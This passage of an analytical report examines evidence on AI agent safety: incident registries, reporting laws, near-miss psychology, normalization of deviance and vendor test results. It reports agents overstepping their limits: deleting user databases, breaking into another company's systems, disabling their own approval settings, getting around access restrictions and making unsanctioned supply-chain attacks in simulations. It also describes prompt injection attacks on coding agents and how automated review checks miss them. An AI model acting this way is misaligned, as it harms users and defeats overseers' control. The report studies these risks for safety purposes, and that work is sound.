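The last two rows contain 242 records but only three cases of harm. If researchers had published another 242 harmless demonstrations, the share of all records that involve harm would have fallen from 24% to 14%, although agents would have been just as dangerous. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and leaving out its records raises the share to 31%.

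The registry's harm rates also show little about whether permission prompts prevent harm. Harm occurred in 8% of records involving agents that asked for approval, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents, but the two groups contain different kinds of records. In the approval group, 23 of the 25 records were reported flaws or demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. The fully autonomous group had many more attacks and failures from real use.

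To estimate the risk of using an agent, researchers would need to know the total number of sessions or actions, not just the number of incidents. The registry can't provide that total because it doesn't record sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Did most of the harm involve attackers?

Wang, Alam and colleagues found that 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use had no attacker, and only two involved prompt injection. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. By contrast, 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers on real products involved an attacker, and 76 were prompt injections.

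This suggests that researchers have concentrated on attacks, while most of the harm to users has come from agents' mistakes. The Agent Incident Registry only partly supports this, since 44 of its 81 cases of realised harm came from attacks and 34 had no attacker.

The two collections follow different rules, which may explain much of the disagreement. Wang, Alam and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, and they counted ten attack campaigns separately from the 72 harms. Even if all ten caused harm, about three-quarters of the total would still have had no attacker. The registry goes back to 2022 and includes some cases in which criminals misused agents. For people using agents for honest purposes, mistakes are a more common cause of harm than attacks in the public record. It is less clear whether mistakes cause most of the harm that agents do overall.

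Some attacks may also be missing from the record because they are harder to notice. People tend to discover a deleted database quickly, but a stolen copy leaves the original in place. If a hidden instruction makes an agent send a customer list to a stranger, the owner may never find out.

Even when an incident becomes public, the report often lacks the details needed to explain it. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, reports seldom give the model and its version, the instructions the product gave it, the earlier conversation, or what the agent had read just before the harmful step. Without these, it is hard to tell whether the agent was careless, had too much access or misunderstood the task, and each of those problems needs a different solution. No one can be sure whether a newer model has already fixed the problem, either.

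### More incidents can mean more or less risk

Sixty-three incidents that met Wang, Alam and colleagues' criteria for replication became public in 2025, and 136 did between January and October 2026. The number without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. But many more people were using agents in 2026, and many used them for longer, so the risk of each session could have risen or fallen.

In the invented scenarios below, the number of publicly known incidents doubles from 100 to 200 each time.

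| Scenario | Sessions in year 1 and year 2 | Share of incidents that become public | Actual incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows quickly | 10 million, then 40 million | 10% in both years | Falls from 100 to 50 |
| Use grows slowly | 10 million, then 12.5 million | 10% in both years | Rises from 100 to 160 |
| Use grows quickly but people report less | 10 million, then 40 million | 10%, then 2% | Rises from 100 to 250 |

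In the first year, there are 100 public incidents. At a reporting rate of 10%, that means 1,000 actual incidents in 10 million sessions, or 100 per million. In the first scenario, actual incidents double but sessions quadruple, so the risk per session halves. In the third, sessions also quadruple, but actual incidents rise tenfold, and the public count understates that rise because the reporting rate is lower.

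It is hard to guess how reporting has changed. After PocketOS, journalists may have looked for similar stories. But victims may have become less likely to report a loss once deleted databases no longer seemed unusual or strangers online had started blaming the owners.

If companies published how many sessions their agents run, readers could distinguish the first scenario from the second, but not from the third. A better approach would be to review a random sample of sessions and count the harmful ones, which would not depend on victims coming forward. The sample would have to be large because serious harm is probably rare, and reviewers would need access to private work. They would also miss harm that appears only after a session ends.

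### Who has to report an incident?

Governments have begun to require incident reports, but mostly for high-risk systems and the most powerful models. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. High-risk systems include those used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

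The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to A&O Shearman (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates. A separate part of the Act already requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

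In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, passed in December 2025, also includes incident reporting (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

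The deadlines in the table come from AI CERTs for the EU, National Law Review for California, and Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* for Illinois.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Two, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
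| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The largest AI developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there may be an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

### Would a deleted database count?

An ordinary deleted database would almost certainly not count as an incident under SB 53. The law covers deaths and injuries caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The loss at PocketOS was serious for the company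 but far below these thresholds.

Some much larger incidents also fall outside the law's reporting requirement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That change would probably still not cover an agent that uses a valid key to delete its own user's database.

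A company can still face legal consequences for an incident it didn't have to report. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

In the EU, whether an incident must be reported depends on the type of system as well as the damage. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which might include a valuable database. But a general coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, so the reporting duty in Article 73 wouldn't apply to it. Makers of powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which could apply in an extreme case if the maker found out what had happened.

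Other laws may require a report for different reasons. Under the EU's data-protection law, for example, accidental loss of personal data is a breach, which the organisation that held the data may have to report to a regulator. If Nadia's charity were in Europe, it might have to report the lost donor records, but that report would go to a privacy regulator and might not be counted as a failure by an AI agent.

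Even the incidents that SB 53 covers may add little to the public record, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests. State legislators and the governor can receive them, but CalMatters (2025) notes that officials may remove details that companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report, with the first due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

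### Should agents have aviation-style reporting?

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

Partly in response, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report problems confidentially to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, though this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

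A similar system for agents could collect the near misses that the public record lacks. For instance, an earlier Railway customer might have discovered that a token meant for managing web addresses could also delete a database. A confidential report could have prompted Railway to fix the problem before PocketOS lost its data. Users could also attach a log of what the agent read and did, which would supply many details that public reports omit.

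Lessons from one product would probably help users of others, because a hazard that nearly causes harm with one company's agent may cause harm with another's. In tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, five current models from four companies repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of sessions. When the researchers removed the suspected cause but kept the task, harm occurred in at most 1% of sessions. Differences between the recreated situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2%.

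Aviation's system probably wouldn't transfer easily. A regulator can encourage pilots to report by waiving penalties, but most people who use agents have no licence to lose, and they would be doing unpaid work to report harm that didn't happen. Logs may contain passwords, customer records or company secrets, so users would have to trust whoever received them. Coding agents also ask for permission so often that, if every refused command produced a report, reviewers would have to find the few important ones among a huge number of harmless disagreements.

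Confidential reporting can also keep useful information from customers. Those choosing between two agents would want to know which had come close to deleting a database more often, but they couldn't learn this from a system that hides companies' names. Companies might also file a confidential report instead of disclosing an incident publicly, although a rule could require both.

Copying NASA's aviation incident reporting system wouldn't reveal how risky AI agents are. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says its reports can't show the total number of incidents or a reliable trend. Aviation accident rates come instead from investigating accidents and counting flights and flying hours.

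There is therefore a good case for copying aviation's incident reporting to find hazards, but a weak one for using it to measure risk. A trial could start with automatic reports of a few clear events, such as a blocked attempt to delete live data. The reports would go to a body independent of the companies, and only with the user's consent. This would spare users most of the paperwork and keep the number of reports manageable. Estimating rates would also require the companies to publish how many sessions their agents ran and let outsiders review a random sample of them.

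## Is this a case of normalization of deviance?

Because the incident record can't show how often agents fail, most people have to judge them by their own experience. Many have run hundreds of sessions in which nothing terrible happened. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger warned that the AI industry was mistaking this experience for security. He compared the industry to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, using Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance".

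The comparison is easy to get wrong, because Vaughan's main finding was that the people at NASA had followed their rules.

### What Vaughan found at NASA

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed, letting hot gas escape through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

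A presidential commission concluded that NASA managers had knowingly broken safety rules under pressure to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan, who was looking for an example of organisational misconduct, began with the same belief. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes choosing the three most controversial violations to study closely and discovering that NASA's rules allowed them.

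A misunderstanding of the word "waive" shows how the commission went wrong. At NASA, a "launch constraint" called for an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had completed that review. NASA put a launch constraint on the boosters after extensive O-ring damage in 1985, and a manager waived it before each later flight, which commission members took to mean that he had ignored it.

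The shuttle's original design did not allow for any O-ring erosion. When engineers first found some, they treated it as a sign of danger, studied it and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage. The shuttle flew again and came back safely. The trouble was that in later reviews, engineers judged new damage against what they had already accepted instead of against the design. Vaughan found NASA repeating the same five steps launch after launch: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch.

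The same thing happened with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. A chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's past experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. Vaughan's CV lists her as the author of that chapter, so it is not independent support for the theory.

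In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why nobody stopped the gradual acceptance of damage. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, it looked routine. Budgets and deadlines made it hard to delay flights for a fault that the shuttle seemed to survive. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, and risk assessments that began as day-long arguments over thick packs of charts had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

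The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan, who blames the disaster on conformity rather than deviance, rejects the comparison. She argues that a person playing Russian roulette knows the gun may go off, whereas NASA's engineers had calculations and successful flights that convinced them it was safe to fly.

Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since even after years of normalization, he and several colleagues recognised the danger that night and argued against launching, but they couldn't persuade those who made the decision.

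### What Rehberger and Willison warn about

Rehberger argues that companies treat a language model's output as reliable when it isn't. The model may not follow its instructions, especially if an attacker has written some of the text it reads. Yet more and more products let a model's output trigger actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful or skip human oversight. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

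In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) recommended Rehberger's essay because it addressed a worry of his own. Prompt injection had not yet caused the kind of economic harm that makes headlines, and Willison wondered whether anyone would care until it did.

Rehberger had been demonstrating attacks for years, including the one in 2023 that made ChatGPT leak a user's email. Those demonstrations are good evidence that trusting a model's output can be dangerous, but they don't show why companies trust it, so the claim that past luck is the reason remains an interpretation. Willison's evidence is the absence of a famous attack, which may be because attackers aren't trying very hard, defences are working, or victims haven't noticed. A year later, prompt injection was still rare among the real-world harms that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected.

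Willison describes normalization of deviance as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards. That is closer to the commission's view of NASA than to Vaughan's. If people are ignoring the protocols, a company can fix the problem by enforcing them. On Vaughan's view, people can drift into danger while following the protocols, so a company with signed approvals and careful tests may have the problem too.

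### Who departed from which standard?

Vaughan advises researchers to explain a case before comparing it with others, because it may not be an example of what they thought, as happened to her with NASA. People who use agents, companies that deploy them and vendors that sell them have made different decisions, so the comparison could fit only some of these groups.

| | NASA before Challenger | User who clicks through prompts | Company that lets agents into live systems | Vendor that changes a default |
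|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier standard | O-rings should not erode | Sometimes a personal limit | Often a rule about who may change live data | Ask before edits and commands |
| Who held it | NASA and its contractor | The user, or only the vendor | The employer | The vendor |
| Departure | Flew with eroded O-rings | Approves without reading | Makes exceptions for agents | Replaces the rule openly |
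| Repeated without serious loss | Yes, until January 1986 | Yes, for many users | Probably, for many companies | Users had done so before the change |
| Did the standard move? | Yes, as engineers accepted more damage | Unclear | Rarely visible to outsiders | Yes, by announcement |

Many users never had a standard to depart from. Someone who clicks "yes" from their first day using Claude Code hasn't normalized anything, even if the vendor intended the prompts as a safeguard. Others start out careful and become less so. To tell whether their standard has changed, we could ask them whether it is acceptable to approve commands without reading them. If they say they should read them, they still recognize the departure, and tiredness or habit better explains why they don't. The students in Vance and colleagues' phone study fit that description, since they still worried about the permissions they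 approved. The programmer who told Salerno and colleagues "I stopped caring" sounds more like someone whose standard has changed. But one person losing interest in prompts is different from a group agreeing that nobody needs to read them.

A company could match Vaughan's account much more closely. In a hypothetical example, an online shop has a rule that software may not change its order database without a person's review. A manager lets an agent make one urgent repair without review, and it goes well. The manager cites that repair when approving the next exception, and eventually the agent has permanent access. Every exception has a signature, and nobody thinks they have broken a rule.

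Normalization of deviance may well be common. LeadDev's respondents reported giving agents wide access, but the survey doesn't show whether their companies ever had stricter rules. The loss at PocketOS is a poor example because, by its founder's account, nobody there knew that the token could delete the database, so they couldn't have come to accept that risk.

Researchers would need old exception requests and meeting notes to find out how a company's rules changed. Vaughan had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents because the presidential commission had the power to demand them. Companies that use agents seldom publish such records.

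Vendors are harder to judge. Anthropic replaced its rule openly. It announced the change to auto mode, explained it and published test results. That openness helps outsiders notice a bad decision, but it doesn't make the decision good or rule out normalization of deviance. NASA also analysed its O-rings, recorded its decisions and discussed them in formal reviews.

Anthropic's choice of baseline matters more. It compared auto mode with how people actually handled prompts, and auto mode did far better. That comparison is sensible, but it also means that users' inattention had lowered the standard that any replacement for them had to meet.

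Isolation was common advice by 2024, and Anthropic no longer repeated it when it made auto mode the default. This is a closer parallel to the O-rings. It isn't clear from Anthropic's public statements why it dropped the advice. New tests may have shown that isolation was no longer necessary, but if the main reason was that several months had passed without a disaster, Anthropic was doing what NASA did.

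Vendors have far more experience to learn from than NASA had. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a failure before Challenger. Even with a failure rate of almost 12% per launch, a run of 24 successes would happen about one time in 20, so the shuttle's record proved little. A vendor with millions of sessions can estimate the rate of fairly rare mistakes, provided it looks for them. But NASA could inspect the O-rings after a flight and measure the damage, whereas an agent that reads a hidden instruction and happens not to follow it may leave nothing to inspect.

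### How lucky escapes affect people

Experiments on near misses suggest why people can learn so little from success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings to managers who had succeeded and those who had escaped failure by luck, but their ratings of managers who had failed were significantly different.

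In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses changed people's own choices. In one, according to their supplementary material, both groups saw data on failures but only one read an extra paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose a riskier option. They also felt safer, although they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely.

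If the same is true of agents, surveys could miss the change. A user might say in two consecutive years that an agent has a 1% chance of deleting something important, yet feel much more relaxed about that risk the second year.

Relaxing somewhat after a good record is reasonable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Nadia, the charity worker, thinks her agent is equally likely to be risky or safe. A risky agent causes, on average, one serious loss and one near miss per 1,000 actions. A safe agent causes each 100 times less often. If the events are independent, the probability that her agent is risky should change as follows.

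| What Nadia observes in 1,000 actions | Probability that her agent is risky |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| No losses, and she can't tell whether there were near misses | 27% |
| No losses and no near misses | 12% |
| No losses and one near miss | 93% |

Nadia should relax if everything goes well, but a single near miss should alarm her and make her more careful. If she counts it as another success, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants tended to do, she will become more confident instead.

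The calculation also shows why people learn more from experience about mistakes than about attacks. If no attacker has ever put hidden instructions in front of Nadia's agent, she would have seen 1,000 uneventful actions whether or not the agent was vulnerable, so her estimate of the probability that it is vulnerable should not change.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. According to a press release on Newswise, the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters alike chose less flood insurance after narrowly avoiding flood damage. Both groups were also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane if they had escaped an earlier one by chance.

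How people respond to a near miss depends on what they notice about it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people took fewer precautions against a hurricane after learning of an earlier near miss that had done no damage, but not when the information about the near miss included obvious harm. The harmless near miss seemed to make people more optimistic, while their general willingness to take risks stayed the same. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Bruce Schneier (2015) quotes related research which found that people underestimate later danger when they think of a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur.

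Most near misses with agents probably look harmless. For example, an agent asks to delete the wrong folder, the user presses "no", and nothing is lost. Telling the user that the command would have erased 12,000 files might make the near miss more memorable, though Dillon and Tinsley's experiments didn't test that.

These experiments mostly involved imagined decisions, and people may behave differently in real ones. Crisis Response Journal's *How near misses* describes a study of real evacuation decisions during two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha was expected to hit South Carolina but struck North Carolina, so some South Carolinians had evacuated for nothing. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave.

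Organisations can learn from near misses too. A study of airline data from 1990 to 2007, reported by 50skyshades, found that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that they knew had caused accidents before. Otherwise, they could miss the warning. Georgetown University cites a Southwest Airlines flight that crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in 2000. The pilots had made a steep, fast "slam dunk" landing, and the researchers attributed the crash to a risky practice that had become common because it seemed to have no bad consequences.

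The airline results suggest that companies will learn to prevent database deletions sooner than prompt injections. A deleted database is a familiar kind of accident, and Railway changed its product within days of one. Prompt injection is a recognised type of attack, but it has few well-known victims. That supports Willison's worry that companies will wait for a damaging attack before acting, although AI companies have already put considerable effort into defences without having had one.

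### Other reasons for accepting more risk

People could also be accepting more risk because experience has correctly taught them that the rules were too strict, as rules written before anyone has used a technology often are. If so, they should relax most about actions they have often seen go well and become stricter after a near miss. Most of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete, which fits this explanation. The short-lived alertness in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fits it less well.

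People may also be giving agents more freedom because models and safeguards have improved, as they have in several published tests. If so, permissions should loosen soon after a safer version appears, mainly among the people who use it, and tighten again if later tests go badly. The smooth growth in Claude Code's longest turns suggests other causes too, but turn length measures how long agents worked, and a safer model might mainly affect what people let them do.

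Competition could push companies to loosen permissions even if they believe the risk is unchanged. In that case, a company should loosen its defaults soon after its rivals do, without changing its internal risk estimates. Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI all removed or loosened strict settings between May and August 2026. That timing is consistent with competition, but the companies might also have solved similar technical problems at about the same time. Outsiders would need to see the companies' internal risk estimates to tell which explanation is right.

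Vaughan would probably regard competition as part of normalization, not an alternative to it, because her explanation for Challenger includes pressure from budgets and deadlines. One NASA manager told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences. Vendors likewise hear from customers every day about the burden of permission prompts, but lose nothing from a hidden instruction that nobody has yet exploited.

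The best-supported alternative is that the prompts never worked well. If that is right, new users should do almost as badly as experienced ones, and clearer prompts should help. Both seem to be true. Anthropic's testers did badly from the start, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did better with clearer prompts. Replacing a safeguard that stops few dangerous actions is different from accepting eroded O-rings. However, bad prompts can't explain why a company would give an agent the password to its live database, or why a vendor would stop recommending isolation.

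Normalization would be the better explanation if a company's records showed that people justified each exception by pointing to the last one that went well, until nobody mentioned the original limit. Their response to warnings would also help. After a near miss or a bad test, people who are following the evidence should tighten their limits, while those who have normalized the danger should find a reason to accept that result too.

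Rehberger would probably reply that the vendors' tests are part of the problem, because an agent that resists known attacks may not resist new ones. Anthropic's own results support him, since one of its models did much worse in a later, harder test than in the first. He might add that a second model reviewing the agent's actions is also unreliable, like the second O-ring that NASA's engineers wrongly counted on to seal the joint if the first failed.

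That reply is strong for attacks but weaker for mistakes, because attackers, unlike honest users, look for whatever the tests left out. It also risks making the charge of normalization impossible to disprove. If neither years without a disaster nor good test results can justify giving an agent more freedom, every increase in freedom looks like deviance. Rehberger could answer that some limits don't depend on the model behaving well. An agent in a sandbox with no passwords and no internet connection can't send anyone's secrets to a stranger, whatever instructions it reads. A company can give its agents more freedom inside such a sandbox without relying on luck, but those agents can't do work that requires outside access, such as answering email.

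## Did growing trust follow evidence of safety?

Before giving an agent more access, people need to know roughly how often it causes serious harm and how bad that harm could be. The best evidence about mistakes is a count of harmful sessions in a large sample of ordinary use. That count is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker may not have tried yet, so it is better to have skilled testers attack the agent and change their approach when they fail. The acceptable rate of harm depends on the possible loss. One bad session in 1,000 might be acceptable for an agent that edits a hobby project, but not for one that can delete a hospital's records.

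Many users who loosened their settings had neither kind of evidence. They mainly had their own experience, which can rule out a high rate of harm but not a low one.

### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose an agent causes serious harm in a proportion p of sessions, and each session is independent of the others. The chance that n sessions all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually call a rate implausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate is the one for which

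(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n.

Some users in Anthropic's autonomy study had reached 750 sessions. A user whose 750 sessions all went well can rule out only rates of serious harm above 0.4% per session (3/750). If the true rate were 0.1%, about 47% of users could truthfully report no serious harm after 750 sessions, but a million sessions would produce about 1,000 serious harms.

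Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 sessions takes 30,000 sessions without a failure. One person running five sessions a day would need more than 16 years to reach that number, although a vendor could reach it quickly.

Wang, Alam and colleagues tested models in reconstructions of reported incidents. When the models caused no harm in 15 sessions of a reconstruction, the researchers likewise concluded only that the rate of harm was below about 20%.

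A user's record can be even weaker evidence than the rule suggests, because the rule assumes that past sessions resemble future ones. If the vendor replaced the model after session 500, only the last 250 sessions tested the current one, and the bound rises to 1.2%. Longer sessions also give an agent more opportunities to do harm. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) models each attempt within a session as a separate chance for the agent to go beyond its task. If that chance is 1% per attempt, the chance of it happening at least once is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. Hundreds of short, supervised repairs are therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely be left to work all night.

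### Why rare losses are easy to ignore

People who learn from experience also tend to give rare events too little weight. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), the psychologists Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered two groups the same gambles. One group read the odds, while the other sampled outcomes on a computer as often as they liked before choosing.

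In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled it. Most people sampled only a few outcomes. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss.

Permission prompts present users with a similar choice. Answering them is a small but certain inconvenience, while turning them off brings a small chance of a large loss. A user who has never experienced such a loss may treat the chance as zero. The experiments involved small gambles, so they can't show how strong this effect is among programmers, who also hear about other people's losses.

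### Flagged sessions are not all sessions

Part of Anthropic's evidence for making auto mode the default was its comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm was more common in those with manual approval (6.3%) than in those in auto mode (2.4%). Anthropic used a model to grade the sessions and says the gap held at every level of severity it tested.

Both percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, so neither is a rate for all sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind were flagged, which could change the comparison. For example, if the systems flagged 1,000 of every million sessions of each kind (an invented figure), Anthropic's percentages would give 63 harmful sessions per million with manual approval and 24 per million in auto mode. If the systems instead flagged 3,000 per million in auto mode, it would have 72 harmful sessions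 per million, more than manual approval. Neither calculation includes harm in sessions that weren't flagged.

Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Suppose serious harm appears in 10% of flagged sessions that involve live systems and 2% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode the user chooses. If 54% of the flagged manual sessions and 5% of the flagged auto mode sessions involved live systems, the overall rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no harm. A difference in work that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

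Anthropic could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning new users one of the two defaults for a few weeks. Its experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence in this respect because people and the automated check judged the same commands.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the check. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the check, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Of these unseen attacks, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the check improved, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, 7% is not the rate at which it would miss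 harmful actions in normal use.

### What 720 failed attacks can show

Anthropic's most impressive result came from a prompt injection test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with automatic review.

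If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario used the same attack, so a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. If the ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. The right figure is probably between the two. Bouke similarly points out that agents' results can depend on one another when the agents share an environment or a model.

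The test also shows less about auto mode than about the models. Anthropic's latest models resisted attacks almost as well in bypass mode, where an average of 0.09% succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so few that the test could hardly show whether auto mode's check stops any attacks.

Willison wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. On August 26, less than three weeks after the announcement, Johann Rehberger published an attack that tricked Claude Code with Opus 5 into running harmful code in auto mode. Rehberger put its success rate at up to 80%, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Crosley explains in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the 80% figure came from very small samples. The attack worked in three of five runs, and a variant worked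 in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

Five runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but enough to show that this attack works far more than 4% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Trajectory Labs tested a fixed set of attacks that its testers had optimised against an older Claude model. An attacker can keep looking for one that works on the current model, so zero successes on a fixed set is weak evidence that it is safe to give an agent access to secrets, however many times the testers repeat the set.

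### Did newer models improve?

Newer models behaved more safely than their predecessors on most published tests. Many of the clearest comparisons are between GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) unless the table lists another source.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
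| Chance that at least one of 15 prompt injection attempts succeeds, from the security company Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Harmful or unauthorised outcomes in deliberately tricky office tasks, with instructions on when to ask the user | GPT-5.6 Sol: 8.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 3.0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access restriction | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| Repeating mistakes from reported incidents, from Wang, Alam and colleagues | Five earlier models: 15% to 35% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 12% |

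Most of these tests deliberately create difficult situations, so their percentages are much higher than the rates users should expect. Wang, Alam and colleagues' result is also uncertain. Their 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs from 9% to 18%, so the model may be no better than the best of the earlier ones. They also had to leave out 45 of their 108 reconstructions, mostly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

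One of OpenAI's tests comes closer to measuring how often models misbehave in ordinary work. OpenAI simulated how each model would have handled its employees' coding tasks and used another model to flag bad behaviour. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 of the more serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol, or about one in 740. In one flagged case, Astra enabled every available action, turned off approval for each one, and then scheduled an automation. Strict settings would give a user little protection if the agent could change them like this.

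OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from other people's, so the rate may not apply to customers. Still, of the results described here, it is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to give agents wider access.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI models a cybersecurity test in a simulated environment and watched for attacks on targets outside the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra did this in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks to see what the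 model would attempt without them.

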